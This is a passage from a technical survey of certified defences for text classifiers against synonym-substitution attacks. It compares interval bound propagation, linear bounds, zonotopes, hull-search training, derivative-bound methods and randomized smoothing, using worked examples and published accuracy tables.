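$$\sum_j d_{ij} \;+\; \alpha \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \min\big(\lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(v_m) \rVert_1,\; \alpha\big),$$

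where $v_1, \dots, v_M$ are random words from the vocabulary and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all coordinates. The first term pulls synonyms together. The last term pushes the random words away until they are at a distance of $\alpha$, after which it has no further effect.

The second force is essential because synonyms have to be close relative to words that the classifier must tell apart, not just close in absolute terms. Halving every word vector would halve all the $d_{ij}$, but a network could cancel the change by doubling its first-layer weights, which would leave its bounds the same as before. The synonym lists also link "good" to "bad" through chains of neighbours, so pulling neighbours together without an opposing force would bring opposites together too. The random words provide a general opposing force, but the loss doesn't treat opposites differently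 from other words.

Wang and colleagues tried the new word vectors with ordinary training and with IBP training. The table gives certified accuracy for the same convolutional architecture on film reviews, Yelp reviews and SST-2, a two-class version of SST.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| New word vectors, ordinary training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
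| New word vectors, IBP training | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

The middle row is the most surprising, because its classifier was trained without bounds yet comes within about four points of IBP training on IMDB and slightly exceeds it on Yelp. Most of the looseness that IBP training has to remove for these shallow networks therefore seems to start at the word vectors. However, the result depends on stopping early. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier for a single epoch because certified accuracy declined when ordinary training continued.

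Combining the two methods added between 5 and 8 points to IBP alone and needed only half as many epochs. Accuracy under the genetic attack also rose, from 74.9% to 86.1% on IMDB, so the classifiers themselves became more robust. (IBP's 76.73% certified accuracy is higher than its 74.9% under attack, which would be impossible on the same reviews. Wang and colleagues ran the attack on a random sample of 1,000.)

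Measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, instead of the sum over all coordinates, cut certified accuracy on IMDB from 84.78% to 60.60%. IBP's bounds depend on all the intervals, but the largest-difference measure narrows only one at a time.

Wang and colleagues also trained on a random part of each synonym list and then certified against the whole list. As the share of synonyms seen in training fell from 70% to 10%, the certified accuracy of IBP alone dropped quickly, while that of the version with new word vectors and ordinary training stayed fairly stable. Pulling a word towards some of its neighbours probably pulls it towards the others too, since neighbours tend to share neighbours.

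### How training tightens the later layers

Even when the input boxes are narrow, intervals widen in later layers because IBP loses the cancellation between positive and negative paths. Mao and colleagues studied this effect using the tightness $\tau$, the exact width of the output range divided by the width IBP computes. In a deep network with random weights, $\tau$ is tiny, and IBP training raises it.

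Training can tighten IBP's bounds because the loss penalizes loose ones. Two paths of opposite sign that nearly cancel have almost no effect on the prediction but greatly widen IBP's interval. Training can reduce the worst-case loss by shrinking such paths or aligning their signs, and either change brings the interval closer to the exact range.

Let $R(\epsilon)$ be the average loss computed from IBP's bounds when the input boxes have radius $\epsilon$, so that $R(0)$ is the ordinary loss. Mao and colleagues prove that, for deep linear networks, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss $R(\epsilon) - R(0)$ never lowers the tightness $\tau$, to a first approximation. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the tightness is the same for every pair of input and output, and that a change in the weights affects the exact radii much less than IBP's radii. Real networks need not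 satisfy either assumption, so the experiments provide better evidence.

The next table compares five ways of training a four-layer convolutional network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Adversarial training uses the most damaging perturbation that a gradient search can find, without computing bounds. COLT is a certified method that does not use IBP, and IBP-R uses IBP only as a mild penalty. SABR applies IBP to a small box around a damaging perturbation instead of to the whole permitted region. Each group of three figures gives ordinary accuracy, $\tau$ and certified accuracy.

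| Training | Pixel changes of 2/255 | Pixel changes of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 81.2% / 0.001 / not reported | 69.3% / 0.007 / not reported |
| COLT | 78.4% / 0.009 / 60.7% | 51.7% / 0.057 / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% / 0.033 / 62.0% | 51.4% / 0.124 / 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% / 0.182 / 57.7% | 48.2% / 0.950 / 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% / 0.803 / 51.3% | 42.2% / 0.977 / 31.0% |

At 8/255, IBP training brings $\tau$ to 0.977, so IBP's intervals are only about 2% wider than necessary. After adversarial training, they are more than 100 times as wide as necessary. IBP training also lowers ordinary accuracy by 27 points. Bounds this tight require the paths between an input and an output to have nearly consistent signs, and few of the functions a network could otherwise compute meet that condition.

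For the smaller perturbations, the same restriction lowers certified accuracy too. IBP has by far the tightest bounds at 2/255 but certifies the fewest images. Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't generally require such tight bounds. When they shrank the box that SABR propagates, ordinary and certified accuracy both improved until the box was 40% of its full width, where $\tau$ fell below 0.5.

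The verifiers behind these certified accuracies are more precise than IBP and can certify a network even when its intervals are loose. Jia and colleagues certify their text classifiers with IBP itself, so their intervals can't be as loose. None of these studies measured $\tau$ for a text classifier, but the narrow gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy shows that the bounds on IBP-trained text models are tight enough to decide almost every case.

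### Why more precise bounds can train worse networks

On images, training with more precise bounds usually doesn't give better results, even though loose bounds force the network into such a restricted form. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on handwritten digits with five kinds of bounds, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.3. They scored each method's precision by how much it could certify on an ordinarily trained network, over a range of perturbation sizes.

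| Bounds used in training | Precision score | Certified accuracy | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

The four alternatives to IBP track how each unit depends on earlier units, instead of keeping only an interval. IBP is the least precise of the five methods, but it produced the best network.

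A perfect training procedure could not produce this result for IBP and hBox, because hBox's bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's. On any given network, hBox can certify every image that IBP can, so the best network for IBP would do at least as well with hBox. The problem must lie in how training searches for good weights, and Jovanović and colleagues point to the last two columns of the table.

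Continuity means that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the bounds. HBox lacks continuity because it uses a plain interval for a ReLU's output when the input interval contains both signs, but switches to the exact relation between input and output once the whole interval is positive.

Suppose $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and two units both compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(x + w)$, where $w$ is a trainable weight, so their difference is always zero. For $w$ between −1 and 1, hBox gives the difference a lower bound of $-1-w$, which approaches −2 as $w$ approaches 1. At $w = 1$ the bound jumps to the correct value of zero. The gradient below 1 does not reflect this jump, and because the bound improves there as $w$ falls, training moves $w$ away from the point where the bound would become exact. IBP's bound also reaches −2 at $w = 1$ but stays there, so it is looser than hBox's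 but has no jump for the gradient to miss.

Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. When the first-layer weights move in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ's bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow rapidly with network size. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the worst-case formula allows a degree of 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient training gets stuck.

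Since the five methods differ in several ways at once, the table alone can't prove the explanation. In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals before every ReLU. Widening them by 1 on each side reduced certified accuracy on the digits from about 86% to 80.0%, so tighter bounds do help when nothing else changes. They then made the amount of widening jump up and down as the bounds moved, without ever exceeding 1. These bounds were tighter than the steadily widened ones. With few jumps, certified accuracy was slightly higher, at 81.8%, but with very frequent jumps it fell to 57.0%, although the bounds were about as tight.

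They also tried to repair the more precise methods by removing the discontinuities or lowering the sensitivity. Improving one property usually made another worse, and none of the modified methods beat IBP.

The pattern has exceptions. On one of the six combinations of network and image set, CROWN-IBP (R) did slightly better than IBP, with 41.1% against 40.4%. Methods that mix IBP with more precise bounds during training also often beat IBP. In text, Xu and colleagues certified slightly more SST sentences after training a Transformer with linear bounds than with IBP. The experiments on continuity and sensitivity all used images, so it is unclear how strongly these problems affect text classifiers.

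### What IBP can certify in principle

Training can make the bounds tight only if a network with tight bounds exists. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev examined whether such networks exist in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020). According to Mao and colleagues, the paper shows that ReLU networks that IBP can certify can approximate any continuous function to any precision. A year later, the same three researchers proved their impossibility theorem, which says that no ReLU network can be fully certified on three points.

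The two theorems are compatible because they have different requirements. The second theorem uses three points, −2, 0 and 2, labelled negative, positive and negative. IBP must certify a single network on all three for every radius below 1, the radius at which neighbouring intervals touch.

The network is continuous, and its output is positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so the output must be zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, IBP's output range for some interval strictly between them includes that value. Applied to −1 and 1, this gives an interval strictly inside $(-1,1)$ for which IBP's output range includes zero. IBP therefore can't prove that the output is positive on that interval, so it must fail for some radius below 1.

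A network with four ReLU units shows how close one can get:

$$h_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}(5x + 5.5), \qquad h_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(5x - 4.5),$$
$$s = \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - h_2) - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - h_1) - 0.5.$$

At a radius of 0.9, IBP calculates an output of exactly 0.5 over the interval around 0 and exactly −0.5 over the other two, so it certifies all three points. At a radius of 0.95 around 0, the lowest actual output is 0.25, but IBP's lower bound is zero, so the proof fails. The output drops by 0.25 near each end of the interval, and IBP subtracts both drops although no single $x$ causes both.

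Larger weights make the output change more steeply and move the radius at which IBP fails closer to 1. With weights of 50 instead of 5 and suitable constants, IBP can certify every radius below 0.995. Some network works for any given radius below 1, but no single network works for all of them.

Mirman and colleagues' theorem can explain only part of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy in practice, although they present it as an explanation for that gap. The usual tests fix the size of the perturbation in advance, and the theorem doesn't rule out a certifiable network when there is some space between the regions with different labels.

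Their second theorem does apply to fixed radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It uses a longer row of points, spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and requires the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius $\alpha$, no such network can be certified on $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more of these points, where the brackets mean rounding up. At a radius of 0.5, certification is therefore impossible on nine or more points. A second hidden layer removes this limit, because one can extend the four-unit network with another pair of units for each further change of label.

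The same construction works for the boxes around texts. Suppose all texts are padded to the same length and the boxes of training texts with different labels never touch. For each training text, a detector can compare every coordinate with the two sides of that text's box. It outputs 1 throughout the box and 0 throughout every box with a different label, because two separate boxes have a gap between them in at least one coordinate. IBP calculates both values exactly, so adding the detectors for each class gives a network that IBP certifies on every training text.

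Such a network would be enormous and would have memorized its training data, so it would be useless on new reviews. Baader and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that a certifiable network is small, that training will find it or that it will classify new texts well. It also doesn't give a practical way to convert an existing classifier, which Mirman and colleagues describe as NP-hard in general. If the boxes of two differently labelled texts overlap, no network of any size can be certified on both. If they don't overlap, the difficulty is finding a certifiable network that also generalizes. The convolutional network of Jia and colleagues classified only 86% of its own unaltered training reviews correctly, which suggests that its architecture and training held it back well before any theoretical limit of IBP did.

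## More precise bounds on the same substitutions

Certified training adapts the network to the bounds. One can also leave the network unchanged and replace IBP with a method that tracks how each unit depends on the words, but this takes more computation.

### Linear bounds

IBP stores two numbers for each unit, while linear bound methods store two affine functions of the input, one that never exceeds the unit's value and one that never falls below it. For the difference $x - x$ with $x$ in $[0,1]$, both units have $x$ as their lower and upper bound. Subtracting these bounds gives zero for every $x$, whereas IBP returns $[-1,1]$ because it has already replaced both units with $[0,1]$. Similarly, adding the units $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ gives $2x_1$. Over the box $[0,2] \times [0.5,2]$, this gives the exact range $[0,4]$, while IBP gives $[-1.5, 5.5]$.

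Affine layers therefore lose no precision, and neither does a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign. If the input $t$ ranges over $[\ell, u]$ with $\ell < 0 < u$, one encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha t \;\le\; \operatorname{ReLU}(t) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(t - \ell)}{u - \ell}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be chosen freely. To get a lower bound on the network's output, one starts from the last layer and replaces each hidden unit with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower bound that is an affine function of the word vectors.

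Take again the network with $h_1 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$, $h_2 = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and output $s = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 - 0.6$. Over the box around "good", "great" and "fine", the input to the second ReLU is always positive, so $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$. The input to the first ranges over $[-1, 2.5]$. With $\alpha = 1$, the lower bound on the output is

$$s \;\ge\; (x_1 - x_2 + 1) + 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2) - 0.6 \;=\; 1.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 0.4.$$

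This function equals 1.4 at "good", 2.4 at "great" and 0.15 at "fine". All three values are positive, which proves that the prediction holds. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.35 from the same box.

The proof succeeds because we evaluate the function at the words. Over the whole box, the same function falls to −0.6 at the corner $(0,2)$, which is worse than IBP's bound. A slope of 0.5 raises the minimum over the box to −0.1, which is the network's true minimum there but still negative. Linear bounds are not always tighter than intervals, and the choice of slope can determine whether a proof succeeds. We can always compute both bounds and keep the better one.

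For a longer text, the method picks the worst word at each position, or uses the dynamic programme described earlier if the attacker can replace only a limited number of words.

IBP failed when we added "superb" at $(2, 3.5)$ to the synonym list, and linear bounds can also fix this failure. The IBP column in the table uses the tighter intervals computed after the first layer.

| List | Lowest output of any word | IBP's lower bound | Linear lower bound |
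|---|---|---|---|
| the three words | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| with "superb" | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| with "passable" | −0.1 | −0.35 | −0.1 |

The linear function takes both coordinates from the same word, so it can't combine a coordinate of "superb" with one of "fine" as IBP did. The remaining failure, with "passable", comes from a real error by the classifier.

LSTMs and attention layers also need bounds on products. If $p$ is at least $\ell_p$ and $q$ is at most $u_q$, then $(p - \ell_p)(u_q - q)$ is never negative, which rearranges to

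$$pq \;\le\; u_q\,p + \ell_p\,q - \ell_p u_q.$$

Suppose $p = x$ and $q = 1 - x$, with $x$ in $[0,1]$. The formula gives the upper bound $x$ on $pq$, and exchanging the roles of $p$ and $q$ gives $1 - x$. Their average, 0.5, is also an upper bound. The true maximum is 0.25, and IBP's bound is 1. The softmax also needs straight-line bounds for the exponential and the division. Each adds some error, and the errors can accumulate over many words or layers.

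Most of the computation is for the hidden units. The upper line for a ReLU depends on the interval of its input, and finding that interval requires a separate substitution back to the words. In a network with $L$ layers of $n$ units, this takes about $L^2 n^3 / 2$ multiplications, compared with about $2Ln^2$ for IBP. With seven layers of 100 units, the lower bounds alone take 21 million multiplications, while IBP takes 140,000 for both bounds. A faster variant computes the hidden intervals with IBP and uses linear functions only for the output. This variant still produced a certificate in the three-word example.

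Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to self-attention in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). Xu and colleagues then built a tool that derives such bounds for any computation graph. In their SST experiments, described earlier, linear bounds far outperformed IBP on an ordinarily trained Transformer but made little difference after certified training, perhaps partly because looser bounds can be easier to optimize.

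### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each unit as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, each of which can take any value in $[-1,1]$. Different units can share the same error terms. A number $x$ in $[0,1]$ becomes $0.5 + 0.5\,e$, and subtracting it from itself gives

$$(0.5 + 0.5\,e) - (0.5 + 0.5\,e) = 0.$$

The result has no width because both copies of $x$ contain the same $e$. Affine layers only add and rescale the coefficients, so they are exact. An unstable ReLU adds a new error term for the gap between its curve and a straight line:

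$$\operatorname{ReLU}(t) = \lambda t + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - \ell}, \quad \mu = \frac{-u\,\ell}{2\,(u - \ell)}.$$

For the box around the three words, this gives an output range of about $[-0.31, 3.15]$, compared with IBP's $[-0.35, 3.9]$. The upper end is exact for the box, but the lower end has barely improved, and the proof still fails.

A zonotope can also start from a region that fits the words better. One way is to give every substitute its own share of the move away from the original word:

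$$v = \phi(x_i) + \sum_{w \ne x_i} \lambda_w \big(\phi(w) - \phi(x_i)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_w \le 1.$$

Each share is an error term with a different scale. With "good" as the original word, both ReLUs are now always active. The output is $1.4 + \lambda_{\text{great}} - 1.25\,\lambda_{\text{fine}}$, which ranges over $[0.15, 2.4]$, so the prediction is certified.

This zonotope also needs far fewer terms than a box. A review with 33 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each needs 264 terms, while boxes need up to 9,900 because each word's 300 coordinates vary separately. However, the zonotope lets the attacker use several substitutes at once in the same position. If each of a word's eight substitutes would raise a score by 0.1, the true maximum increase is 0.1, but the zonotope allows 0.8. Some excess is unavoidable with long lists because every zonotope is symmetric about its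 centre, while the hull of the words may not be. For example, the hull of three words is a triangle, which has no such symmetry.

Zonotopes are also less flexible than linear bounds at an unstable ReLU, because they must enclose it between two parallel lines. In the earlier example of $\operatorname{ReLU}(t) - (t + 1)$ with $t$ in $[-1,1]$, linear bounds with a lower line of slope 1 give the exact range, $[-1,0]$, while a zonotope gives $[-1.5, 0]$.

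The calculation takes one forward pass through the network, but the number of error terms grows along the way. Every unstable ReLU and every product of two uncertain quantities can add one, and later units must store a coefficient for each. In a Transformer, attention alone creates many such products. Implementations can merge small terms into a plain interval to save memory, but the merged terms can no longer cancel. *Fast and Precise Certification for Transformers* (2021), by Gregory Bonaert and colleagues, derives zonotope rules for dot products and the softmax, and uses them to certify Transformers against synonym substitutions.

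### Searching the hull instead of bounding it

Dong and colleagues train on damaging points in the convex hull, which is a more precise region than the one IBP uses, but their method gives no certificate. It computes the weights $\lambda_w$ of a point in the hull as a softmax of unrestricted numbers, so an optimizer can change those numbers freely without leaving the hull. For each batch of training texts, the optimizer takes ten steps toward weights that make the prediction differ as much as possible from the prediction on the original text. The network then learns to classify the original correctly and to keep the two predictions close.

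Like any attack, the search can miss the worst point, so it doesn't give an upper bound on the loss. But the network doesn't have to keep any intervals narrow. The table compares the two kinds of training by accuracy under the genetic attack and then under PWWS.

| Data and model | IBP training | Hull search |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 64.7% / 59.6% | 79.0% / 77.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 75.0% / 69.5% | 78.2% / 76.2% |
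| SNLI, bag of words | 75.0% / 72.1% | 76.3% / 75.1% |
| SNLI, attention | 73.7% / 67.9% | 74.5% / 72.8% |

The LSTM gains the most, which fits the earlier explanation that long recurrent paths make IBP training difficult. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews is also higher, at 82.5% compared with 76.8%. The other models gain at most about three points under the genetic attack.

The convolutional network's 69.5% accuracy under PWWS can be lower than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified for the same kind of network because the certificates cover only the synonyms that pass the language-model filter. Dong and colleagues applied the filter to the genetic attack but not to PWWS, so PWWS could use words that the certificates exclude.

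Hull training also changes the word vectors, because the bad point is a weighted average of several words' vectors and the gradient adjusts all of them. Dong and colleagues froze the resulting vectors and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. It kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM trained on GloVe vectors. Wang and colleagues' certified results with retrained word vectors also suggest that much of the vulnerability comes from how far apart synonyms' vectors are.

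Because the search needs only gradients, it also works on BERT, where IBP alone failed. It raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB from 16.4% to 70.2%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

The same search becomes an attack if the final mixture is converted back into words. Zhao and colleagues used this attack to reduce the accuracy of an undefended BERT to 5.68% on IMDB. Their combination of an IBP encoder and BERT kept 78.29%, less than two points above its certified accuracy of 76.45%, which leaves little doubt about its true robust accuracy.

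### Bounds on derivatives

Another approach limits how fast the output can change as the word vectors move. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* introduces the growth bound matrix (GBM). For a function $F$ with several outputs, the entry $M_{ij}$ is an upper limit on $|\partial F_i / \partial x_j|$ throughout some region. If the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ stays in that region, the mean value theorem gives

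$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

For one affine layer, $M$ contains the absolute values of the weights, and the formula is the same as IBP's rule for the radius. The paper also claims that the largest single entry of $M$ limits the change in the output when changes are measured by their largest coordinate. This is false because the bound must sum over the inputs. For $x_1 + x_2$, both entries are 1, but raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 2.

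The region where the limit holds depends on the architecture. For a convolutional layer followed by max-pooling, the matrix entries come from the filter weights alone, so the limit holds for every text. One matrix therefore serves the whole dataset, but the bound it gives is loose for long texts. Suppose a filter spans three words, a review has 33 replaceable words, and swapping any one of them can change a filter output by at most $c$. The pooled value can change by at most $3c$, because each filter output depends on only three words. The GBM formula adds the contributions of all 33 words, so it allows a change of up to $33c$. IBP avoids this error with max-pooling.

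For an LSTM, the limit covers only the last update, with the current word, the previous state and the memory each confined to a box. Earlier words affect the prediction through that state and memory, so a proof for a whole text would also have to bound how much substitutions can change both, by chaining the limits through every update. All the entries of $M$ are non-negative, so effects of opposite sign could not cancel along the chain, and the bound could grow over a long text as IBP's does.

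*S-GBT* adds limits on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the first derivatives change. If $T_{ijk}$ is an upper limit on $|\partial^2 F_i / \partial x_j \partial x_k|$, its inequality is

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|.$$

This bound is correct but weaker than the GBM inequality. The matrix $M$ limits the first derivatives everywhere in the region, so the first sum is enough, and the second can only loosen the bound. For example, if $F(x) = x^2$ on $[-1,1]$ and $x$ moves from 0 to 1, the true change is 1. The limits on the first and second derivatives are both 2, so the GBM inequality gives a bound of 2 and the new one gives 3.

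Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the actual derivative at the original text. In the example, that derivative is zero, and the bound becomes exactly 1. But this version requires a smooth function. The function $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ has derivative zero at −0.5, and its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the formula would wrongly give zero change between −0.5 and 1. Max-pooling causes the same problem when the maximum moves to a different part of the text. The paper recommends smooth activations and average pooling, although the convolutional network it describes uses max-pooling.

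Penalizing second derivatives during training may still make a network more robust in practice, but the reported figures don't prove robustness over all permitted texts. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* claims a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, and *S-GBT* claims 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics. Both figures are accuracies under PSO, an attack that searches for damaging combinations of substitutes.

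The next table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by accuracy under PSO, for convolutional networks.

| Training | IMDB | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% / 1.4% | 72.6% / 4.9% |
| IBP | 81.7% / 75.9% | 63.1% / 54.8% |
| GBM | 90.2% / 84.3% | 72.8% / 67.3% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% / 92.3% | 63.3% / 90.7% |

In the last row, accuracy is higher under attack than without one, which is possible because *S-GBT* attacks only texts that the network already classifies correctly. Multiplying the two Yahoo figures gives the share of all texts classified correctly under attack, about 57%. The GBM figures are the same as in the earlier paper, where accuracy under attack is always below ordinary accuracy, so they probably count all the sampled texts. If so, the claimed gain of 23.4 points over GBM is a loss of about ten. The same calculation for IMDB gives 73% for S-GBT, compared with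 84.3% for GBM.

Turning the GBM inequality into a certificate for the convolutional network would not be difficult. Let $d_j$ be the furthest that any allowed synonym lies from the original word in coordinate $j$ of the text, and let $w_y$ and $w_k$ be the last layer's weights for the correct class and a wrong one. The prediction holds if, for every wrong class $k$,

$$s_y(x) - s_k(x) \;>\; \sum_i |w_{yi} - w_{ki}| \sum_j M_{ij}\, d_j.$$

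Neither paper reports how many texts pass such a test. Because the bound adds up over long reviews, that number could be far below the accuracy under attack.

Training with GBM penalizes the sum of the entries of $M$, so it needs no synonym list, and the network doesn't specialize in the substitutions on a particular list. It is also faster than IBP. For an LSTM, one pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for IBP. The penalty more than halved the sum for the LSTM, from 96.50 to 45.33. That drop alone doesn't prove that the network is more robust, because a network could compensate for smaller penalized weights with larger ones in the final layer, so the accuracies under attack are better evidence.

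The same caution applies to the GBM results for BERT. Under TextFooler, another word-substitution attack, accuracy on 500 IMDB reviews was 90.6%. The experiments use a frozen BERT to supply word vectors and train only the layers above it. A bound on those upper layers doesn't limit how far a changed word can move BERT's output, so it can't certify the whole model.

### Randomized smoothing and the size of certified models

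All the bounds so far require access to the network's weights and a rule for each of its operations. Randomized smoothing, described earlier, only requires running the model many times, but its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the majority vote, not to a single run. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to large language models, whose size and restricted access make weight-based methods hard to use.

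CluCERT keeps a random selection of $s$ out of $n$ words and replaces the rest with similar words. If an attacker changes $d$ words, the chance that the selection includes at least one of them is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

The winning answer must lead every other answer by more than $2\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how much the replacements can affect the result. With 20 words, four kept and $\gamma = 1$, one changed word requires a lead of more than 40 percentage points, and two require almost 74. Three would require more than 100, so no certificate is possible. IBP, by contrast, can cover a change to every word, provided each new word is on the synonym list.

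The certificate also counts changes only in a shortened version of the text, which the language model reduces to its most important words. The argument further assumes that the replacements depend only on the visible words. But if the method looks up synonyms of the hidden words, as its worked example suggests, an attacker's word can affect the result even while hidden. The guarantee then depends on whether $\gamma$ accounts for that effect.

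BERT's base version is the largest model in these comparisons for full synonym lists with no limit on the number of changes. Zhao and colleagues certified it against the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues, using two methods. The word-replacement smoothing of Ye and colleagues certified 69.20% of IMDB reviews and 80.63% of Yelp reviews. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which combines an IBP encoder with added noise, certified more reviews on both datasets. Neither method passes intervals through BERT itself.
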